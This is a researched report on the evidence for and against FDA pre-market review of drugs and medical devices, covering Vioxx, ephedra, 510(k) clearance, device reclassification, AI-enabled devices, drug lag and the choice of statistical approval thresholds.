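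The first strong signal of Vioxx's heart risk came from a trial that Merck ran to show the drug's advantage. The trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel injuries. But 0.5 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. That is about 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group.

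The FDA received these results in June 2000. Because no patients took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of every five heart attacks to account for the whole difference.

Scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety trials of Vioxx, but the agency asked only for precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The label warned of heart attacks and strokes from April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the trial results. That year, researchers who included unpublished data from FDA reports in their analysis found a statistically significant rise in serious blood clots among Vioxx patients, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

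The decisive evidence came from a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. This one had a placebo group, and in September 2004 it showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug that month. The extra risk became apparent after patients had taken Vioxx for 18 months.

The colon trial had about 2,600 patients, fewer than many companies enrol before approval, so a trial of ordinary size could have found the danger if it had lasted long enough and included a placebo group. Kapczynski notes that Merck came under pressure to study heart risks properly only when it wanted approval for a new use and had to run more trials. The FDA's veto gave it some influence over a drug already on sale, but only because Merck wanted another approval.

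Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, suggested that from 1999 to 2003 it caused 27,000 to 55,000 more deaths than similar drugs would have. Carpenter and Ting call the memorandum containing his estimate controversial. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* mentions a potential worldwide total of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The figure comes from applying the colon trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to more than 80 million users. It is probably much too high, since patients in the trial took Vioxx every day for a long time, while many other users took it only briefly.

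Even the low end of Graham's range is more than 250 times the death toll from the Elixir, which nobody had tested. Vioxx had far more users, partly because it had passed the FDA's review and doctors trusted it.

### Powers over drugs already on sale

When the Vioxx results came in, the FDA had few options between persuading a company and taking its drug off the market. It could usually only negotiate over a new warning, and most promises to run follow-up studies were voluntary. Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which allowed the agency to:

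- order a company to study a serious risk after approval
- order a change to the label when new safety information appears
- require a plan to control a drug's risks, for example by letting only trained doctors prescribe it.

The Act also required the FDA to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million patients by 2012. Until then, the FDA had relied mainly on reports of suspected side effects. By one estimate, over 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported, and such reports are especially poor at revealing an increase in something as common as heart attacks. Companies also had to post the results of many trials on a public website, which partly addressed the problem of failed trials going unpublished.

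The FDA can order studies only after finding that ordinary reports and searches of health records would not be enough. The EPA faced a similar but stricter requirement with chemicals. Fines for ignoring an FDA order can reach $10 million in a single proceeding. By comparison, Vioxx had sales of about $2.5 billion in its last full year.

Companies have often been slow to finish the studies they commit to when the FDA approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, soon after Congress passed the Act. Companies had made 85 such commitments for these drugs. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31 percent) and had sent the FDA results for another 8. The other 51 were outstanding, although some may not yet have been due. The review covers only one year's drugs, but Kapczynski also writes that companies rarely complete such studies on time. She thinks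 the government should find out why before it lets drugs onto the market with less evidence.

Part of the reason is probably the same as for chemicals already on the market. The company loses very little if a study is slow, but a bad result could end its sales.

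## Did pre-market review make drugs and medical devices safer?

No country has randomly assigned patients to strict or loose regulation, so nobody knows how many injuries pre-market review has prevented. Thalidomide injured far more babies in West Germany than in the United States, but that comparison involves only one drug and one unusually stubborn reviewer. Researchers have had to look for cases in which similar products happened to be regulated differently.

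The obvious measures of harm are unreliable. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes an attempt to count British safety notices. Manufacturers issued 62 notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Manufacturers had probably started to report much more, since devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years. Counting notices can therefore make a country that enforces reporting well look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

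Regulators also review the riskiest products most strictly, so those products may do more harm than lightly reviewed ones even if the review works. And injury counts leave out the harm prevented when a dangerous product never reaches the market.

### Devices approved first in Europe

In the 2000s, the maker of a high-risk medical device in the European Union chose and paid a private organisation, called a notified body, to certify it. This body checked that the device was safe and worked as intended, but the maker did not usually have to show that patients did better with it. The FDA generally wanted clinical evidence of both safety and effectiveness. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart devices newly certified in Europe and found that only seven also had US approval. The lag between European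 certification and US approval was three to seven years.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) compared devices approved first in Europe with those approved first in the United States. It covered 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices certified in Europe between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27 percent) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14 percent) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, type of device, company size and regulatory pathway, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe.

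That figure is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because only 11 devices in the American group had a problem. An alert can also concern anything from a confusing manual to a fatal fault. The sample was mostly heart devices (245 of 309), according to Healthcare in Europe's *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform*.

A bigger weakness is that companies chose where to seek approval first. Of the devices that Europe approved first, 103 had no US approval. Some companies may have gone to Europe because they doubted that their device would pass in the United States. American patients would still have benefited from the stricter rules, but the two groups of devices would have differed from the start. The factor of 2.9 would then not measure the effect of FDA review on any given device.

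The American rules may also have protected some Europeans, in which case the comparison understates the rules' effect. One of the researchers told TCTMD (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*) that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a device. But doctors could not always find such results, because companies had published the main trials for only 37 of the 75 devices that the researchers classed as major innovations. The EU has applied stricter device rules since 2021, so these figures describe an older system.

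### Drugs approved just before a deadline

If review makes drugs safer, hurried review should make them less safe. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. If it misses too many deadlines, it could lose money for its staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that these deadlines strongly affected when the FDA approved drugs. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a waiting drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

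In March 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn that drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline had more safety problems. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, whereas Carpenter's team put only 28 percent in that group. The two sides evidently disagreed about when many of the approvals had happened. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that deadlines affected safety, saying "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" in a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

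Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings, the most serious the FDA puts on a label, but said the agency's own list had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result a good deal.

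The 2012 study covered 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure must be based on very few drugs.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline even if reviewers don't rush. Carpenter and his colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing drugs approved near the deadline with others the FDA had approved after a similar length of time before 1992, and they still found a difference. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli write that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

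*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) later found a similar pattern in drug approvals around the world. Approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospital admissions, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This pattern is harder to attribute to the drugs themselves, because the date of approval doesn't affect how dangerous a drug is, although officials may leave their hardest decisions until the end of the year. Hurried review probably lets more safety problems through, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is also about the quality of review, so it can only suggest what would happen without any review.

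### Problems found after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, measured how often new risks emerge after FDA approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. Seventy-one (32 percent) had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 new black-box warnings, 59 other safety announcements and three withdrawals. The first event typically came about four years after approval.

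Most of these events changed what doctors knew about a drug without changing the judgement that it was worth having, so they don't show that the FDA makes a mistake a third of the time. Only three of the 222 drugs, about 1.4 percent, left the market for safety reasons. But the study has no comparison group of unreviewed drugs, so it cannot show how many problems review prevented. It mainly shows how much trials leave undiscovered. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers noted that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

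The study does allow comparisons among approved drugs. Drugs with accelerated approval, which can rest on an indirect sign of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate, which supports Carpenter's finding, although the two studies covered some of the same drugs. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events, possibly because the evidence for them was clear. Fast review seems to be a problem mainly when regulators are rushing to meet a deadline.

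*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 percent) later had some safety action. This is a much higher share than Downing's team found, but most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing's team did not count. Six of the drugs received a new black-box warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

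### Recalls and clearance by similarity

Most medical devices never go through anything like drug approval. Their makers use a procedure named after section 510(k) of the 1938 Act, which requires them to show only that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. This is legally a notification, but the company has to wait for the FDA to clear the device. The company usually does not have to run a clinical trial.

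Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, compared 28,556 devices that had come through either 510(k) clearance or full approval. About 97 percent of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so do nearly all devices. Devices with full approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and their rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high.

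Full approval almost certainly does not make devices more dangerous. The FDA reserves it for products such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators, which can kill when they fail, whereas a faulty bandage rarely does. The study shows that high-risk devices remain riskier than ordinary ones even after strict review, but it cannot measure how much riskier they would be without that review.

Recall rates also vary widely among devices that took the same route to market. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) covers 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2023. Companies recalled 6.2 percent of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4 percent of the rest. Within plastic surgery, the rate was about 4 percent for lasers and similar equipment and nearly 15 percent for implants and fixation devices, a group of only 41.

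*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains why similarity to an older device does not establish that a new device is safe. At best, the comparison shows that the new device adds no new hazard and works as well as the old one. If the old device was dangerous, the new one may be too. Small changes can also add up over generations until a device has little in common with the first one in the chain.

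Grandfathering had a wider effect on devices than on drugs, since an untested old device could also serve as the evidence for new ones. For example, *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before the 1976 device law, and the FDA's website had no information about their safety. Six others had no public summary. The summaries for the last three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data.

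The FDA eventually applied the stricter test to one use of mesh, the repair of sagging pelvic organs through the vagina. It had cleared the first such product in 2002, and many women later sued the makers over pain and other injuries. In 2016 the agency moved these products into its highest risk class and required full approval. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling them because they had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA could have reached the same conclusion before the first sale if it had required the same evidence then.

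Larger studies suggest that bad predicates are a real but limited problem. A Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, means that a device could well cause serious injury or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices with Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. It found that 44 percent had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own and that 48 percent later became predicates themselves, both of which the rules allow.

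In *Association between regulatory submission characteristics*, Everhart and colleagues studied a much larger group of 35,176 cleared devices. About 94 percent cited only predicates with no ongoing recalls, and fewer than 1 percent cited predicates with three or more. MedTech Dive reported that devices in that small group were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled themselves. They may have inherited a fault, or they may belong to a type of product that often goes wrong. In either case, the FDA could reasonably ask for more evidence before clearing such a device.

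### Device types moved to lighter review

The best evidence that lighter review can be safe comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Class III devices generally need full approval, Class II devices usually need clearance based on their similarity to a device already on the market, and makers of Class I devices generally only have to register. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as soft contact lenses, down a class. Rogers compared the types it moved with similar types that stayed in their class, before and after each change. This method removes trends that affected both groups, and Rogers found no sign that the groups had been diverging beforehand.

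| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Device types | 12 | 56 in the main analysis |
| Patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA filings | Up 72% in patent filings |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm reported | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down 61–71%, deaths probably down as well |

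Some of these percentages are changes from very small numbers. The 600 percent rise in new firms was from about one to seven every ten years for each type of device. Deaths in the group that moved to Class I had averaged 0.2 a year for each type, so even a 70 percent fall would prevent only about one death per type every seven years. Still, harm fell, or at least did not clearly rise, while more companies entered the market, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that less review always means more injuries.

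The FDA chose these devices because it thought it could move them safely, and for many of the shifts to Class I it used a cutoff based on past reports of harm. The results therefore apply to devices near the border between two classes. They are weak evidence of what would happen if the FDA stopped requiring approval for a new kind of heart valve.

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler points out a different problem with an earlier draft. The FDA's database of injuries added reports from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, just when the agency was moving many devices to Class I. If the database missed most injuries before these changes, similar trends in the early years are weak evidence that the two groups were alike.

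Rogers has since used insurance records to divide injuries by the number of procedures for 15 of the device types, and found that harm fell by at least as much. This accounts for changes in how often doctors used the devices, but only partly for changes in reporting. Fiedler's objection therefore weakens the claim that deregulation reduced injuries, but has less force against the more modest claim that there was no large increase.

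The age of a technology also seems to matter. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes reported harm more serious only if that type has existed for less than about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the estimate is 63 years. These figures come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, so the exact years mean little. But the general pattern makes sense, because testing a product before sale is more informative when nobody yet knows how it fails.

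### How lawsuits may have replaced review

Removing a weak review might do no harm, but it is less clear why it would make devices safer. Rogers's explanation is that the move to Class I also exposed companies to more lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared its device. Once the device no longer needed clearance, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries.

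If this explanation is right, large companies should have responded more than small ones, because a small company can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy (Shavell's "judgment-proof problem"). Rogers found that large companies became much more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, and that harm fell less among small companies. The share of injury claims against small companies that ended in bankruptcy also rose sharply.

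In 2015 the FDA dropped clearance for another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the legal defence, so the change removed review but left liability as it was. Rogers found no improvement in safety, which fits the theory that lawsuits had caused the earlier improvement. Safety did not detectably worsen either, so clearance by itself had apparently done little to make these low-risk devices safer.

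The earlier improvement therefore doesn't show that review is harmful, because the change removed both a weak review and strong legal protection for companies. Congress or the courts could in principle have removed the protection and kept the review. The distinction between the two still matters for the riskiest devices, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full FDA approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Patients with these devices depend more on the quality of the FDA's review.

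Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for injuries has a reason to charge more for dangerous products and insist on precautions. The proposal depends on whether victims can identify the cause of their injury, which is easier with a broken implant than with a pill that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack.

### Dietary supplements and ephedra

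Dietary supplements show how liability works without pre-market approval. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products in the United States without proving that they are safe or effective. It must notify the FDA 75 days before selling a product with a new ingredient, but Congress exempted ingredients already on sale at the time. To remove a supplement from the market, the FDA generally has to show that it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk".

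Ephedra, a plant that contains the stimulant ephedrine, was one of the grandfathered ingredients. Millions of Americans took it to lose weight or improve their athletic performance. By 1997 the FDA had received hundreds of reports of harm, including heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and proposed a limit on the dose. The GAO criticised the evidence for the limit, because individual reports could not show which dose was dangerous. The FDA withdrew the proposed limit in 2000.

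The industry was best placed to provide further evidence but had no duty to do so. Metabolife, the leading ephedra seller, had told the FDA that it knew of no serious reactions. In 2002 it handed over more than 13,000 customer complaints, some about heart attacks, strokes and seizures. In 2003 the research institute RAND reviewed the existing trials for the government. It found that ephedra and ephedrine helped people lose about two pounds a month more than a placebo did, and at least doubled the odds of problems such as palpitations and psychiatric symptoms. The trials were too small to measure the risk of a heart attack.

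Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke in February 2003, and the case became national news. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, seven years after its first proposal. A manufacturer challenged the ban and won in a lower court, but lost on appeal in 2006. Congress passed a law that year requiring supplement companies to report serious reactions.

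The FDA approved the diet drug Redux (dexfenfluramine) in April 1996. In July 1997 doctors reported damaged heart valves in women who had taken a closely related drug, usually in combination with another. The FDA gathered more heart scans, found abnormalities in about 30 percent of the patients, and asked the makers to withdraw Redux and the related drug, which they did that September. Pre-market review did not keep Redux off the market, but the FDA acted within about ten weeks of a clear warning, whereas it took years to act on ephedra.

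Two products cannot show which system is safer overall. Valve damage was also easier to recognise as a side effect than a heart attack, which many people have without taking ephedra. Most supplements probably do little harm, and one approved drug, Vioxx, may have killed far more people than ephedra did. But the uncertain data that kept ephedra on sale would have been a reason to refuse to approve it as a new drug.

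Lawsuits had some effect. By 2003 insurance had become so expensive that some companies stopped selling ephedra before the ban. But Metabolife kept selling ephedra for years despite the complaints, and filed for bankruptcy in 2005 with many claims still unpaid. Liability seems to have worked less well here than in Rogers's study, perhaps because it was harder to prove what caused each injury.

### AI-enabled medical devices

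Medical AI already goes through FDA review, usually by the 510(k) route. Typical products highlight a suspected tumour on a scan or move an urgent case to the top of a radiologist's list. Lunde (2026) searched trial registers, published papers and FDA records for evidence on all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
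| Link to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Test of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Companies ran 32 of the 34 trials, and most measured accuracy, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). Radiology accounts for 78 percent of the FDA-cleared AI devices, but only about 1 percent of the radiology devices were linked to such a trial.

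An accurate device doesn't necessarily help patients. A program that reads scans may correctly spot a small stroke that the doctor had already seen, or find harmless growths that lead to unnecessary surgery. It may also raise so many false alarms that staff begin to ignore it. Accuracy tests on stored scans would miss most of these problems, which depend on what people do with the result.

The study does not show that the devices are harmful, though. It is better evidence about what clearance requires than about how many patients these devices have hurt or helped. Its search could have missed trials that companies registered under another name or ran abroad, and the FDA may have seen unpublished tests. Some products also do not need their own trial. If a program only sharpens an image or measures the width of a blood vessel, a check against expert measurements may be enough.

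Rogers's results suggest that light review works best for old products with well-known faults, but many AI devices are new. Two programs can have the same purpose and similar average accuracy yet fail on different patients because their developers trained them on different data. When regulators clear a device because it resembles an older one, the older device's good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI program than for a steel bone screw.

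Lunde's study recommends that the FDA clear Class II and III AI devices only after the company has registered a prospective trial. That would be expensive for simple tools, and a software update could make the trial's results out of date. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) puts more weight on repeated checks in the hospitals that use a device, since the same program can perform differently with different patients and equipment. It also calls for special methods to evaluate large language models. In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on testing generative AI devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards, and took comments until 19 October.

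## What did drug review cost in delay and lost innovation?

Review takes time, and some patients die before it is over. The delay it causes in patients' access to useful drugs is called drug lag. The FDA's critics think that drug lag, together with the loss of drugs that companies never developed because testing cost too much, has done more harm than review has prevented.

Critics of FDA drug review argue that officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and some of them will testify before Congress. If the FDA holds back a good drug, nobody can tell which of the people who die of heart disease or cancer it would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Out of Control,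 calls the deaths caused by delay an "invisible graveyard".

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), hearings that criticised an approval were too frequent to count.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* criticizes the FDA's defenders for always citing thalidomide. But the critics' argument that a harmful drug's victims are easier to identify than patients who die waiting fits thalidomide much better than Vioxx. Most people whom Vioxx harmed had ordinary heart attacks, so they were about as hard to identify as those patients. Patients can also draw attention to delay. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS drugs. The Reason Foundation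 notes that officials also worry about criticism for holding up cancer drugs.

### Wardell and the beta blockers

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, did the most to document the lag. His *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. His *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) reported a similar ratio in nine fields of medicine up to March 1979. When both countries had introduced a drug, Britain was first about twice as often as the United States. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis.

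More drugs do not necessarily mean healthier patients, so the argument soon turned to particular medicines. Heart drugs were the critics' best case. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while several appeared in Britain. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs, and that this official distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs.

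Beta blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. One of them, propranolol, was on sale in the United States from the late 1960s for a limited set of conditions. Econlib therefore oversimplifies when it reports that beta blockers were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics usually quote Wardell's estimate that another beta blocker, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks.

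Practolol was an awkward example of harm from regulatory delay because it had damaged the eyes of some British patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The FDA thought propranolol was an adequate substitute, but Seidman points out that some patients with asthma or heart failure could not take it.

Wardell's estimate of 10,000 lives is plausible. In a large American trial that ended in 1981, 7.2 percent of heart attack patients on propranolol died over about two years, compared with 9.8 percent on a placebo. At that rate, doctors would have to treat nearly 400,000 patients to save 10,000. But the trial came two years after Wardell's estimate, and the benefit was much less certain before then. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol for this use without the FDA's permission, so the delay withheld evidence and advertising from them more than the drug itself.

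Wardell's aspirin example also looks different in hindsight. In 1969 an FDA official stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevents second heart attacks. The National Institutes of Health later paid $16 million for a trial of the same question, and Wardell expected that it might show how much harm the delay had done. In that trial, published in 1980, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on a placebo. Researchers established the benefit only later, by combining the results of several trials. Blocking the research was a serious mistake because it delayed finding the answer, but a single earlier trial might well have given the wrong one.

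The FDA at first denied that there was a lag. In 1973 an official told the Senate that Americans were not missing any important drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the FDA itself decided what counted as known. Time's *The Drug Lag* reports that Schmidt later conceded that the lag existed. Wardell testified in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly after changes in its management.

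### Peltzman's missing drugs

Wardell could count only drugs that someone had developed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many drugs the 1962 law had kept from being developed. He used figures from 1948 to 1962, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors, to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), a sympathetic account, puts the prediction at 41 a year and the actual number at 16. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference.

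Congress had wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so some of the fall might have been a benefit. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but he found little sign of this. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on useless drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because companies faced less competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

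The sales test is weak because doctors may go on prescribing a useless drug for years if nobody runs a proper trial, and many patients get better anyway. When experts reviewed drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962, they found that only 12 percent were effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. That figure exaggerates the problem because it excluded any drug with even one unsupported claim, and the review covered about 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses, or nearly five each.

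Economists objected mainly to Peltzman's other assumption, that nothing but the law had changed. Scientists might already have found the easiest drugs. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain to separate these causes. British companies had access to the same science and also remembered thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would also have fallen only threefold without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of each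 new drug. Their more careful estimates are that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for a little over a third of the total increase.

The comparison with Britain may underestimate the law's effect, because Britain had begun safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also wanted to sell in America. But it cannot rule out the effects of other differences between the two countries, and it counts a minor variation on an old drug the same as a breakthrough. Peltzman was probably right that the law suppressed a good deal of innovation, but wrong to blame it for all of the decline.

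### Faster review since 1992

In 1992, drug companies began paying the FDA fees in return for review deadlines, which has let economists study the effects of faster review. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) weighed the benefits of earlier access against the added harm from unsafe drugs. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), put the gain at the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and the loss at no more than about 56,000. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at $16.6 billion at most.

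The economists calculated the years gained by estimating what earlier sales were worth to patients and companies, then converting the money into years of life, not by following patients. Their upper limit on the years lost also looks too low, because it relied on side-effect reports sent to the FDA, which miss most heart attacks. In 2005 David Graham's team estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional heart attacks in the United States, 44 percent of them fatal, which implies at least 38,700 deaths. If each person who died lost a year and a half of life, Vioxx alone would account for all 56,000 years. At five years each, the loss would cancel the lower estimate of the years gained.

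However, it is unclear how much of Vioxx's toll was due to the speed of its review. Merck had not designed its approval trials to measure heart risk, so a few more months spent reviewing them might have changed nothing. The first strong warning reached the FDA 13 months after approval. Only a much slower review would have caught it, and reviewing all drugs at that pace would have delayed every other drug too.

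Americans now usually get new drugs first. Nicholas Downing's team found that 64 percent of the medicines approved in both the United States and Europe went to US patients first, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), from Friends of Cancer Research, reports that the share for cancer drugs is 94 percent and that the median review took 207 days at the FDA and 422 in Europe. The US leads partly because companies apply there first. These figures compare the US with Europe, so they don't measure delays common to both, and they don't address Peltzman's complaint about drugs that nobody develops.

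### Choosing a threshold for each disease

The FDA must decide how much proof to require, as well as how quickly to review drugs. Some useless drugs do well in trials by chance, and some good ones do badly. Researchers usually design a trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing and a good one has about an 80 percent chance. In a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold stops more useless drugs but also more good ones.

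Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that would do the least expected harm. Let *a* be the chance that a useless drug passes and *b* the chance that a good drug fails. If half of all drugs tested are good, a simple version of their calculation is:

expected harm per patient = ½ × *a* × (harm from side effects) + ½ × *b* × (harm from missing a good drug)

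An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), uses national health statistics to measure both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Side effects count as 0.07 for every drug. Rejecting a good drug counts as 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, which already had good treatments. So for pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

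With those figures, a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group gives these results:

| Useless drug passes | Good drug fails | Harm per 1,000 patients, pancreatic cancer | Harm per 1,000 patients, prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19% | 69 | 6 |
| 27.9% | 1.2% | 14 | 10 |

The looser threshold cuts the expected harm by four-fifths for pancreatic cancer but raises it by about three-quarters for prostate cancer.

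In the full model, Isakov and colleagues also choose the size of the trial. They weigh the harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and the harm to everyone else from waiting while researchers recruit more people. They put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

The best threshold depends on the number of patients as well as the severity of the disease. Prostate cancer had about 3.7 million patients in the 2015 data and pancreatic cancer about 23,000. When a decision will affect millions of people, it makes sense to run a bigger trial, which can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. One rare form of viral pneumonia is nearly as mild as prostate cancer on the same scale, yet its best threshold is 4.5 percent, looser than the usual standard. The rule that mild diseases need stricter proof therefore holds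 mainly for common ones.

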